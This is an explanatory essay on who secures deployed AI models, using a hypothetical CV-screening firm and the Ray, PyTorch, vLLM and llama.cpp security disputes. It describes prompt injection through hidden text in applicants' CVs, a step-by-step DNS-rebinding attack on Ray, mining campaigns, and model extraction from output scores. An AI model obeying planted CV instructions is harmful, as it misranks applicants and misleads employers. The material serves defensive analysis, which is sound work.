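# Who is responsible for securing deployed AI models: infrastructure security, model-level threats and the EU AI Act

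## The layers of a deployed AI system and who controls them

A deployed AI system is a trained model in use, together with the computers, software and data needed to use it. Securing it means protecting all of these against people who want to steal from the system, change what it does or stop it from running. Several organisations share this work, because usually one company trains the model, others write the software that runs it, another rents out the computers and another sells the finished product.

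Many makers of AI tools say that cybersecurity is outside their scope and should be handled in the network, servers and cloud on which their tools run. That division is reasonable for a stolen password or an unpatched server, but less obviously right for attacks that need no break-in, such as a document that misleads the model reading it. The question is also a legal one in the European Union, where the EU AI Act sets security requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in uses that the Act lists as risky, such as screening job applicants.

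### A CV-screening firm and the parties around it

For example, a small firm might build a CV-screening system from an open-weight model and sell it to employers. An open-weight model is a large language model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone with the file can run it. The firm fine-tunes its copy by training it a little further on old CVs and the grades recruiters gave them. It then loads the result into a free open-source serving framework, a program that holds the weights in memory and answers requests over a network, and runs that program on rented cloud machines. Employers upload CVs and get back a ranking.

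The firm is hypothetical, but its choices are ordinary. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a research system for screening CVs in Japanese job hunting, makes a similar case for companies running an open model themselves, because CVs contain names, career histories and personal values that are put at risk when sent to a commercial model. If the company runs the open model on a rented cloud, the CVs still leave its building, but they do not go to a model company.

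Six parties are involved in the system. The cloud company owns the machines. The tool maintainers write the serving framework and the libraries around it. The model developer trained and released the original model, the firm put the pieces together and sells the result, and the employer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The applicant has no account on the system, but the text of their CV goes straight into the model. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) models a dishonest applicant as an attacker who fully controls one PDF, including its invisible text, and who knows that employers screen by machine but cannot see or query the system.

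### What there is to protect

Security engineers classify harms as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard known as prEN 18282, takes its definitions of all three from an older international standard. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or processes. Integrity means "accuracy and completeness", though OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, more usefully describes it as guarding against improper modification or destruction. Availability means that authorised users can reach and use a resource on demand. The firm loses confidentiality if applicants' CVs leak, integrity if someone tampers with the ranking, and availability if the server goes down in the week that applications close.

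Learned models don't fit neatly into these categories, because an attacker can often succeed partially. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) therefore splits confidentiality into four degrees of reading and integrity into four degrees of changing. For instance, someone who cannot open the weights file may still infer its properties from how the model behaves. The paper also describes how control over one part of a system gives weaker control over the parts that depend on it. A person who can change the training data at will can influence the model but not dictate it. Similarly, a person who can rewrite one component of the input can add to the input as a whole, and through it influence the output. The applicant is in this second position without having broken into anything.

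*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on language models sold as cloud services, treats the model's behaviour as a separate asset. This behaviour includes which requests the model should refuse and whose instructions it should follow when they conflict. Of the 120 studies coded for the survey, 44.2% concern the integrity of that behaviour. Studies of availability and cost, accountability, and whether customers get the model they paid for together make up 13.3%. The 44.2% figure is, if anything, too low, because the survey included only a sample of the research on behavioural integrity.

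### From the hardware up

The bottom layer consists of processors, memory and network equipment, and the data centres that house and power them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) classes the equipment as hardware and the buildings, computing capacity and storage as infrastructure, but a firm that rents them buys both as one product. An attacker might want the computing power itself, which is expensive, or a way past the virtualisation that separates one customer's machines from another's. Only the cloud company can change anything in this layer. According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), the cloud company customarily secures the hardware and virtualisation, while customers secure their data, identities, configurations and applications.

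The next layer is the network and operating system. Attackers want access to it because whoever controls the operating system can usually read and alter what runs on it, including weights and CVs. On bare rented machines, the firm installs and patches the operating system, decides which ports are exposed to the internet and issues the login keys. It has more control than the buyer of a finished service, so it has more to secure. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the AI security coalition CoSAI, marks all five of its layers, including the model, as "customer-owned" when customers deploy their own model this way.

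The model tooling runs above the operating system. It includes the serving framework, its libraries, and any other tools the firm uses to train, test or connect the model. According to Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, framework code usually ships separately from the model, and the model generally cannot run without it. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that the dangers here are mostly mundane. A serving program without authentication lets a stranger use up costly computing time and copy or tamper with the models, and some workflow tools even let the stranger run code on the host. A login page doesn't help if the login code is flawed. Google's *Risks* gives the example of TorchServe, a widely used serving tool whose critical flaws reportedly let attackers execute code remotely. Maintainers can change the code and the defaults, including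 whether the program requires a password, while the firm chooses the version, the settings and how soon to update.

Serving software also saves money by processing several customers' requests together and reusing earlier work. Zhou and colleagues explain that this lets one customer's requests affect another's response times, and that researchers have used such timing to infer strangers' prompts. If the CV firm serves all its employers from one machine, those employers are exposed to each other in the same way.

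The next layer is the weights. Google considers that attacks on them could be as damaging as attacks on the code of ordinary software. In the example, the original weights are public, so nobody needs to steal them, but the fine-tuned version has value to a rival and may contain traces of the CVs used to train it. A saboteur would want to alter or replace the file. The model developer decides what goes into the release but loses control of each copy once it is downloaded. It can publish a better model later, but only the firm can replace the one in use.

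Data enters the model first in training and then as input. Someone who alters the training data can change what the model learns, and someone who reads it may find personal details. More parties control the data than control any other part of the system. The model developer collected the original text, which typically includes text that strangers wrote on the open web. The firm chose the CVs for fine-tuning, and recruiters graded them. Once the system is running, the employer writes the job description and the applicant writes the CV.

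The top layer is the application, which consists of the web page with its login, the code that combines the firm's instructions, the job description and the CV into one prompt, and the filters on inputs and outputs. Attackers may want to improve a candidate's ranking, obtain other people's files or cause an outage. The firm writes this code, and the employer cannot change it but decides how to use the ranking. A manipulated ranking does less harm to an employer who has a person read the rejected CVs than to one who rejects candidates automatically.

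If the firm had instead called a commercial model over the internet, the seller would control the weights, the serving software and the interface, and the firm would control only the application and the prompt.

Published schemes disagree about what counts as infrastructure. Google includes frameworks, storage, serving and training. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a method for finding threats to generative AI, puts storage, serving and training in the model layer but lists training-data poisoning under infrastructure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* limits infrastructure to facilities and computing capacity and puts frameworks and serving software in a separate category. So a tool maker who assigns security to "the infrastructure" may mean the cloud company or, in Google's usage, a layer that includes the tool itself. A narrow definition avoids this ambiguity by limiting the infrastructure layer to hardware,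 network, operating systems, cloud accounts and access controls. The model layer is then the trained model, its training data and its behaviour in response to inputs, with model tooling between the two layers.

### Conventional and AI-specific security

In prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC define conventional cybersecurity simply as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity". This is a definition by subtraction, and everything hangs on what counts as specific to AI. For that the scope clause supplies a list:

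- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning)
- manipulation of pre-trained components that go into training (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion)
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Conventional requirements still apply to the infrastructure underneath, but the draft leaves them to other standards.

The same loss can occur on either side of this line. A thief who logs in with stolen credentials and copies the firm's fine-tuned weights has breached conventional security. A customer who submits thousands of CVs and trains an imitation on the rankings has used the service more or less as intended. The second case is a confidentiality attack as the draft uses the term, which covers extracting a model through its observable outputs and interfaces.

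The list reflects a difference between ordinary software, whose rules a developer writes, and a model, which learns its rules in training. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that developers change a model's rules only indirectly, by changing the data and settings used to train it. An AI-specific vulnerability is a weakness that exists because the system learned its behaviour through training.

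Flaws in a model are therefore harder to fix than flaws in conventional software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts conventional flaws, which a small code change often fixes, with well-known weaknesses of AI systems that have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for more than a decade, for instance, with little progress on robustness. The difference is one of degree, because conventional systems also have some long-lived flaws that can't be patched. Ordinary IT also has shared catalogues of known flaws and types of weakness and a common severity score, whereas AI has no widely accepted equivalent, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The CV firm can look up whether its version of the serving framework has a published vulnerability, but it has no comparable place to look up its own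 fine-tuned model.

Access control also cannot protect every trust boundary, meaning a line inside which a system accepts data or commands without checking them. Firewalls and logins guard these boundaries in the infrastructure layer, but Zhou and colleagues identify one that nothing guards. The model should trust the firm's instructions most, the employer's request less and the applicant's CV least, but it receives all three as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and nothing in current models enforces the difference. A login check cannot help, because the system is supposed to accept the CV and use it in the ranking.

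The two kinds of security are still linked. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a conventional code-injection flaw, which can let an attacker rewrite the model's input, making it possible to attack the model's behaviour. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), an adopted European standard, accordingly treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity and includes a principle on securing the infrastructure.

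### Where an attack enters, where it can be stopped, who answers for it

Arguments about responsibility often treat these three questions as one. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* helps separate the first two by listing, for each risk, where it arises and where organisations can reduce it. A companion list assigns the controls to "model creators", who train or develop models, and "model consumers", who build products with them. The CV firm is both, because it fine-tunes a model and builds a product on it.

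| Risk | Where it arises | Where controls can reduce it | Who holds the controls in the CV example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights file | Weakly secured storage or serving systems | The same systems | The firm, for its fine-tuned weights |
| Cloning the model through queries | An application that allows too many queries | Rate limits in the application | The firm |
| Poisoned training data | Anywhere from the original source to storage | Data cleaning, access control and integrity checks, early in development | The developer for the original data, the firm for its own |
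| Prompt injection (instructions planted in the input) | The model, which can confuse instructions with data | Input and output filters; training and testing of the model | The developer and the firm |

A stolen file is taken from the same place where the threat enters, so the advice to secure the servers addresses that threat. Poisoned data can enter in one place and take effect in another. A stranger can plant a web page that ends up in the original training data and affects the firm's rankings only years later, when the firm can no longer filter what the developer collected. The entry point of prompt injection is ambiguous, because the hostile text arrives in the applicant's CV but works because of a weakness in the model.

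Being able to prevent a security failure is different from being responsible for it. Google blurs this distinction a little by heading its assignments "Who can mitigate" and then explaining them by who is responsible for the controls. The maintainers of the serving framework could turn authentication on by default, but that does not mean they owe the firm's customers anything if they leave it off. An employer may also hold the firm contractually responsible for a defect that only the model developer could have prevented.

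*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's views between them. Its 272 participants leaned towards holding model developers primarily responsible for AI security vulnerabilities. Some objected in anonymous comments that the vulnerability lies in the AI system, not the model, and that even ordinary software vendors are difficult to hold responsible for their flaws. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The model developer is often best placed to make a model harder to trick, and the deployer is best placed to limit the damage a tricked model can do, but neither fact determines who pays for that damage.

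CoSAI wants exactly one party to be accountable for each component, to end the common pattern in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the limits of the model. The EU AI Act assigns responsibility by role instead of by component. The main roles are the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. In the CV example, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. One company can also hold several roles. AI News, reporting on the ETSI standard, gives the example of a financial firm that fine-tunes an open-source model to detect fraud and so counts as both developer and system operator. The CV firm would also hold both of these roles, though it may be the smallest company in its chain.

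## Why AI tools leave security to the infrastructure

When the CV firm reads its tools' documentation, it will learn how much of the security work falls to it. Many tools come with a security disclaimer, a statement by the tool maker that whoever runs the tool is responsible for some or all security. Tool makers' reasons for these disclaimers are better than they may appear, but they hold only if operators know about this responsibility and the network can provide the protection that the tool doesn't.

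### What tool makers disclaim

Ray, PyTorch, vLLM and llama.cpp are typical examples. Ray runs Python programs across a cluster, a group of machines that work as one, and companies use it to train and serve models. PyTorch is a library for building and training neural networks. vLLM and llama.cpp are serving frameworks, and llama.cpp is especially popular for running open-weight models on one's own hardware.

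AI tool maintainers often ask operators to run the tools only in a trusted network. Ray's *Security* states that security and isolation "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", because Ray runs any code it receives, including an intruder's. The maintainers make the "platform providers" who supply the machines responsible for a controlled network, and expect developers to write their applications with this in mind. Ray also doesn't isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other, so anyone who needs that isolation has to run several clusters.

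The *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 similarly describes the features that spread work over several machines as "intended for internal communication only". To save time, these features neither check who is connecting nor encrypt messages, so anyone on the network can run code with the privileges of the person running PyTorch. vLLM uses the same features, so its *Security* guide for version 0.16.0 describes all traffic between machines as "insecure by default" and requires an isolated network.

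Other disclaimers ask operators to load only models they trust. PyTorch's security policy warns that "Pytorch models are programs", so running a stranger's model is as risky as running a stranger's code. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* advises always running untrusted models in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment such as a virtual machine. The main worry is a model file that runs hidden code when someone opens it. But both policies also count a model as untrusted if it was trained on data from unknown sources. Taken literally, that covers nearly every open-weight language model, including the CV firm's, because developers train these models on text from all over the web.

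Some statements go further and exclude whole classes of problem. llama.cpp's maintainers accept security reports only about listed parts of the code. For the server, they exclude the web interface, experimental features, features they don't recommend for untrusted environments, and bugs that let an attacker bring the service down. In *security*, the contributor ngxson (2026) proposed narrowing the project's definition of a vulnerability, and the maintainers merged the change in January 2026. Neither PyTorch nor llama.cpp counts the issues covered in its advice on secure use as vulnerabilities of the software.

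Operators can follow an instruction to isolate the network, but an out-of-scope notice gives them nothing to act on. The notice mainly affects whether a problem is reported privately, gets a security fix and receives a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of known software flaws.

### The argument and its premises

The tool makers don't set out a complete argument, but their statements rest on four premises:

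1. Tool makers cannot know where their software will run.
2. Access control and isolation are more mature in the infrastructure layer than in AI tools.
3. Repeating them in every tool costs effort and gives users false assurance.
4. The operator controls the environment, and the tool maker does not.

If these are true, conventional cybersecurity, such as logins and network isolation, belongs in the infrastructure and not in the tool.

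The same copy of Ray might run on a student's laptop, on a cluster that several university departments share, or inside a bank with its own login system. No single form of authentication suits all of these places, and on a sealed network, checking every message only slows the work down. But tool makers can choose a safe default without knowing where the software will run. The serving tool TorchServe, for example, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until someone changes the setting, according to its *Security Policy*. Defaults matter most to operators who change nothing, and they are also the most likely to have missed security warnings.

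PyTorch's developers made the opposite choice for the TCPStore, a component that machines in a group use to coordinate, and vLLM's developers did not anticipate it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a vLLM service meant only for private networks. vLLM let operators set a private address for the service, but PyTorch listened on every network interface regardless. An attacker who reached the service could send it malicious data and take control of the server. An operator who followed the instructions could therefore still have an open port unless a separate firewall blocked it.

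A stronger reason is that infrastructure security is mature. Firewalls and cloud access controls are older than any of these tools, and cloud companies employ whole teams to maintain them. Google Cloud publishes advice on hardening Ray for customers of its managed clusters. *Implementing best practices*, from the enterprise software company Red Hat, describes a platform that automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster customers create. A firm on that platform gets these protections even if nobody there has read Ray's disclaimer, but it gets them because Red Hat took on the work. A disclaimer doesn't ensure that anyone will. On a rented machine without such a platform, whoever starts Ray is responsible for securing it.

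The argument about false assurance comes from *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) by Anyscale, the company that develops Ray. Anyscale wrote that it had seriously considered adding authentication but held back because it feared offering "the facade of security" to users who would then neglect to secure their clusters properly.

vLLM has a feature that illustrates the danger. An operator can set an API key, a password that programs send with each request, and might reasonably conclude that the server is locked. In fact the key protects only web addresses that begin with /v1. A stranger who can reach the server can use the model without a key through another address, /invocations, or halt it through /pause. vLLM's maintainers themselves warn operators not to rely on the key alone. PyTorch had a related problem with an option for loading model files safely, which its maintainers recommended as secure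 to their knowledge. OSV's *PyTorch* records a way for a malicious file to run code even with the option on.

In both cases the protection is incomplete or faulty, and the natural remedy is to complete or repair it. It's also unclear why an operator would be more likely to overestimate a password than a firewall rule. Anyscale conceded in the same post that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as an additional layer in a future release.

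Security work takes considerable effort, particularly for small projects. Volunteers maintain llama.cpp "on a reasonable-effort basis" and ask for at least 90 days to fix a reported flaw. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, reported ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp but were unable to complete the disclosure process with the maintainers. When they checked a version on 1 June 2026, five were still unpatched, including two severe memory errors in the server, so they published their own patches. Maintainers with this much to do have good reason to refuse extra duties, but a firewall can only reduce the number of people able to exploit a memory error in llama.cpp, not correct it.

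Operators control the environment. The CV firm decides which ports to open, and the maintainers of its serving framework will probably never hear of the firm. But operators can't fix a risk they don't know about. Oligo Security, a company that investigated attacks on Ray in 2024, talked to industry experts who had never heard of the interface that the attackers were using. It also found that many ready-made deployment templates bound Ray's dashboard to 0.0.0.0, which makes a program accept connections on all of a machine's network interfaces. Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing clusters, encouraged the same setting. The setting doesn't expose a machine to the internet if a firewall protects it, but it removes one of the obstacles to an attack. It is therefore hard to call an operator careless for trusting the deployment guide more than the security page.

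### Which functions a lower layer cannot complete

A classic paper on network design helps to separate the security work that can move to the infrastructure from the work that can't. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark argued that some functions of a communication network can be complete and correct only with the knowledge and help of the programs at the two ends. The network can supply a partial version, which may be worth having for speed, but the programs still need to do the full job.

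Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The data can be corrupted on the first disk, in either computer's memory, on the network or on the second disk. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these risks. A reliable copying program therefore reads the finished copy back, computes its checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and copies the file again if the checksum doesn't match the original's. Once the program does this, better checks in the network only reduce the number of retries.

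The paper also describes a case of false assurance. A network at MIT checked data on each hop between relay machines, so programmers assumed that their transfers were reliable. But nothing checked the data while it sat in a relay's memory, and one faulty relay occasionally swapped pairs of bytes. It corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them with old printouts by hand. The programmers' misplaced trust was much like the kind Anyscale feared, except that they trusted the lower layer.

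Saltzer, Reed and Clark apply the same reasoning to encryption. If the network encrypts the data, the application has to trust the network with the keys. The data then travels unprotected inside the receiving machine, and the application still has to check who sent it. They do give the network one security job, encrypting everything that leaves, so that a careless or malicious program can't leak information to outsiders. They distinguish this from deciding which user may see which data.

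Ray's disclaimer works if that distinction doesn't matter on a given cluster. A firewall can control which machines connect to Ray. Ray's maintainers assume that everyone on those machines may do anything, in which case no further control is needed. But if some people or programs inside the network shouldn't have full control, something has to check what each request would do before allowing it. Ray itself could do this, or a proxy, which is a program that filters traffic before it reaches another program.

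vLLM's maintainers recommend such a proxy. It lets through the addresses that customers need and blocks the rest, including /pause. This is security outside the tool, but it isn't independent of the tool. The operator has to know what each of vLLM's addresses does in order to write the list, and has to look again when a new version adds one.

The end-to-end argument also partly supports the tool makers. PyTorch is a lower layer than the CV firm's application, and PyTorch's developers can't decide which employer may read which CV, so they are right to leave that decision to somebody else. But it belongs in the firm's application, one layer above PyTorch, whereas the disclaimers mostly leave security to the network below.

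Conventional security belongs in the infrastructure, but it doesn't follow that all security does. The policies of PyTorch and llama.cpp make the two easy to confuse because they group different kinds of threat under one heading. Their advice on secure use covers both network isolation and prompt injection, and PyTorch's also covers the recovery of sensitive training data from a model's weights. The maintainers don't count anything on these lists as a vulnerability. That is a sensible rule for sorting bug reports, because nobody can fix prompt injection by editing a library that multiplies matrices, but it doesn't mean the infrastructure will prevent the attack. If a model ranks job applicants, for example, a firewall or login check has to let their CVs through, including any that contain hidden instructions. A sandbox can stop a tricked model from damaging the rest of the machine, but it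 can't correct the ranking.

### Ray's job interface and the disputed CVE

Ray is a good test of the argument because its developers openly defended their position and attackers then exploited the consequences. Ray's dashboard is a web page for monitoring a cluster. The same port, 8265, also serves the Jobs API, an interface that programs use to run commands on the cluster. Until late 2025, Ray could not require a password for either, so anyone who could reach the port could run any code on the cluster.

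In 2023, the security company Bishop Fox (2023) and two other parties disclosed five flaws in Ray, including this missing authentication. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one, CVE-2023-48022, saying it was neither a vulnerability nor "even a bug". The company argued that Ray exists to run code for its users and that its security boundary lies outside the cluster. By this reasoning, anyone who can send the dashboard a request is already entitled by design to run code, so an attacker gains no privilege from the lack of a login.

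This reasoning is consistent, since a command line isn't vulnerable merely because it runs commands. But the reasoning depends on a boundary around the cluster, and many clusters had none.

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using the job interface for at least seven months. The oldest trace dates from 5 September 2023, before the CVE was public. Oligo counted hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines, and most of those it identified already contained cryptocurrency miners or remote-control programs. Some machines also held passwords to live company databases, keys to cloud and payment accounts, and credentials that would let an attacker replace a company's published models. On clusters that were training or serving models, attackers could tamper with the training or alter the answers customers received. Oligo valued the machines and computing power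 that attackers might have taken over at almost a billion dollars.

In its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale described the affected clusters as "misconfigured" and released a tool that checks for open ports. It warned that the tool can miss an open port if a firewall forwards traffic to it from a port with a different number. It also said that clusters on its own paid hosting service were safe because they have authentication enabled. Anyscale therefore did not rely on network isolation alone where it was the operator. This doesn't quite contradict its description of the other clusters as misconfigured, since a hosted service has to face the internet and a private cluster doesn't.

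### How a disputed label hides a flaw

Most security teams use scanners rather than examining every program by hand. These commonly list the packages and versions installed on a machine and look them up in databases of known vulnerabilities. The CVE entry for Ray is labelled "disputed" because the vendor, Anyscale, contests it. The organisation behind the catalogue doesn't rule on who is right, and the entry stayed public with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and a note of Anyscale's position.

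The label also made the flaw harder to detect. Oligo found in March 2024 that Google's OSV database had no entry for it and that many scanners ignored disputed CVEs. A scanner was the tool most likely to alert people who had missed the warning in Ray's documentation, but these scanners would not flag the flaw.

Scanner makers have a reason to skip such entries. A scanner that checks only version numbers can't detect whether outsiders can reach a cluster, so it would flag every copy of Ray, including the well-isolated ones. It also couldn't recommend an upgrade, because no fixed version existed. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a database that does include the flaw, rates it critical and lists no solution.

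The disputed label kept some scanners from reporting the flaw, but a scanner that connects to the machine over the network can still detect it. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) describes a remote check for the flaw on a running Ray dashboard and advises the owner to review the security boundary. Tenable published it on 19 April 2024, the month after Oligo's report. OSV has since added an entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, which is still flagged as disputed.

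### 230,000 exposed servers

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), written for Oligo, describes a second campaign against the same interface. The attackers first sent job requests across the internet containing a command to contact an address they were watching, so they could identify the servers that would run their code. They then submitted scripts, apparently written with a language model, that measured the cluster's resources and used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine. To avoid notice, they used only about 60% of the processors and disguised their mining software as ordinary system processes. They also shut down rival miners on the same machines.

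Lumelsky and Elbaz observe that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". Anyscale had made nearly the same point in 2023 to explain why the missing login wasn't a vulnerability.

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, the number that drew the most attention. They confirmed only "a portion" of these as vulnerable or already compromised, without saying how many, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Even the count of exposed servers is doubtful, because it is hard to reconcile with counts by Censys, a company that scans the internet, in its *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) and in a later report by Cybersecurity Dive.

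| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 315 | Machines with an exposed Ray dashboard | Censys |
| March 2024 | "Thousands" | Ray servers compromised by attackers | Oligo Security |
| October 2025 | 183,000 | Internet addresses associated with AI services of all kinds | Cybersecurity Dive, from Censys data |
| November 2025 | More than 230,000 | Ray servers exposed to the internet | Lumelsky and Elbaz |
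| Early 2026 | More than 294,000 | Internet addresses associated with AI services of all kinds | Cybersecurity Dive, from Censys data |

The two counts from 2024 may be compatible, because one dashboard can serve a cluster of many machines. The later ones are harder to reconcile, since Oligo's figure for Ray alone is larger than Censys's figure for all AI services a month earlier. Lumelsky and Elbaz also describe the trend inconsistently, as a rise from a few thousand servers to more than 200,000 and, in a caption, as a tenfold increase. Scanning companies recognise services in different ways, and honeypots may inflate some totals. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the attacks themselves, which Oligo documented in detail, but nobody has shown that attackers took over anything close to 230,000 servers.

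### Authentication as an option

Ray had no authentication of its own until version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. Every machine in the cluster, and every program connecting to the cluster, must now present a secret token if the operator has turned authentication on. It was off by default, although Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced on Anyscale's behalf that it would at first "ship as an opt-out", which normally means on by default.

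VulnCheck, a company that can assign CVE numbers, treated the insecure default as a flaw in its own right and registered it as CVE-2025-34351 on the day of the release. The entry had been withdrawn by 2 December. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the entry did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model" and also conflicted with the disputed CVE of 2023.

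Some rule of this kind is necessary, because without one researchers could register a CVE for every program that does something dangerous on purpose. But the rule gives the vendor's documentation a lot of weight. If the documentation assumes a trusted network, the lack of a login counts as a design choice, no matter how many operators run the software on untrusted networks. Similarly, GitLab's *PyTorch* lists an advisory about PyTorch's distributed features as withdrawn because it described "known functionality". The new Ray entry had also carried a note that the vendor recommended turning authentication on and planned to make it the default.

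Rejected entries are harder to find than disputed ones because the US database omits them from search results by default. Other databases don't always do the same. GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) still rated the rejected flaw as critical in May 2026 and listed it as having no solution, although users of version 2.52.0 could have turned on authentication.

### An attack from inside the boundary

The strongest evidence against relying on the network alone comes from a flaw that Anyscale has never disputed. CVE-2025-62593 affects developers who run an older version of Ray on their own laptops. Such a developer may have followed the disclaimer exactly, with no port open to the internet. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains how an attacker gets in anyway:

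1. The developer visits a malicious web page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement.
2. The attacker uses a trick called DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the Ray program on the laptop as the same site. The browser's usual barrier between different sites then no longer applies.
3. A script on the page sends Ray a job request. Ray tried to block requests from browsers by rejecting those whose browser label began with "Mozilla", but in Firefox and Safari a script can change the label.
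4. Ray runs the attacker's command on the laptop.

In this attack the request comes from the developer's own machine, so a rule that admits only trusted machines lets it through. The end-to-end argument predicts this kind of problem, because the network lacks the information to tell the developer's request from the attacker's. A token supplies that information, because the malicious page can't read or guess it. Saglam calls tokens "a direct and effective control" against such attacks.

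Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw by replacing the faulty check. On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. Anyscale confirmed the listing was accurate. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function* (2026) describes another flaw of the same sort, still present after that fix, which lets a web page delete jobs or shut down services on a Ray cluster. It affects versions before 2.54.0, and the attack works only if the dashboard is reachable and token authentication is off.

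Anyscale's treatment of these flaws is a little odd. The company regarded Ray's lack of any check on who submitted jobs as a feature, but it treated a weak check that an attacker could get around as a vulnerability and issued a fix and an advisory. A principled explanation is that the attack on the laptop crosses a boundary that Ray's developers had promised to defend. Still, under this practice, a tool maker who promises less will have fewer vulnerabilities on record.

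Authentication in Ray was still optional in August 2026. By November, Ray's documentation described turning it on by default in stages. From version 2.59, it is on by default for clusters that a Python script starts on the local machine. If someone starts Ray from the command line without having created a token, Ray prints a warning and starts without authentication. Version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster, including those spread over many machines. According to Ray's development documentation, the command in that version stops with an error if the token is missing, and an operator who wants no authentication must disable it explicitly. Clusters on older versions keep the old behaviour until someone upgrades them.

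So Anyscale dropped its argument about false assurance but kept its argument about isolation. The maintainers still tell operators to run Ray in a controlled network, with good reason. The token never expires, Ray stores it as plain text, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Everyone on the cluster also shares the same token, so if the CV firm ran two employers' jobs on one Ray cluster, the token would keep strangers out but wouldn't stop one employer's job from reaching the other's CVs.

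## Model theft by copying and by querying

Good infrastructure security can stop an intruder on the CV firm's cluster from copying the CVs or the fine-tuned weights. It can do little about a rival who signs up as an employer and trains an imitation model on the rankings, because the firm sells the access the rival needs.

### Copying the weights file

Stealing a weights file is an ordinary data breach with an unusually valuable target, so the tool makers' case for leaving security to the infrastructure is at its strongest here. How much security is enough depends on who wants the file. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the US think tank RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

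- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee
- SL4: leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations
- SL5: the most capable of those organisations, when the theft is a top priority for them

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to access the weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report.

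The attackers in SL4 and SL5 are a threat to the developers of the most capable models, but probably not much of one to a small firm with a CV model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) credits the attackers at the top level with "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art", so defenders have to prepare for techniques that nobody has published. The standard's first revision only came out in May 2026.

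Leading developers generally don't publish a rating on RAND's scale. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had tightened the protection of its weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. That sounds closest to SL3, though Anthropic did not claim a level. Some of the remaining work is basic. According to *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, although developers would probably confine them to data centres in time. The EU AI Act requires protection against theft for the most powerful models, and the code of practice under the Act includes a security commitment.

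Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make another model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five-level approach to research ideas and finds 44 ways to steal them. These ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

### Recovering a layer from the output scores

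Firewalls let paying customers through, and encryption protects a model's answers only in transit, so neither stops a customer from using those answers to reconstruct part of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted exact information about the weights of commercial language models from their answers. Before that, it was unclear how much a customer could reconstruct. The attack no longer works as published, but it shows how ordinary features of a service can leak part of the model.

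A language model chooses its next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. It first condenses the prompt into a list of *d* numbers, called the hidden vector *h*. Its last layer is a matrix *W* with one row per token and *d* columns, and the scores are *W* times *h*. The vocabulary is much larger than *d*. The smallest version of LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, computes 32,000 scores from a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers.

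Suppose a model has four tokens and *d* = 2. The first row of *W* is (1, 0), so the first token's score is the first number in *h*. The last row is (2, −1), so the last token's score is twice the first number, minus the second.

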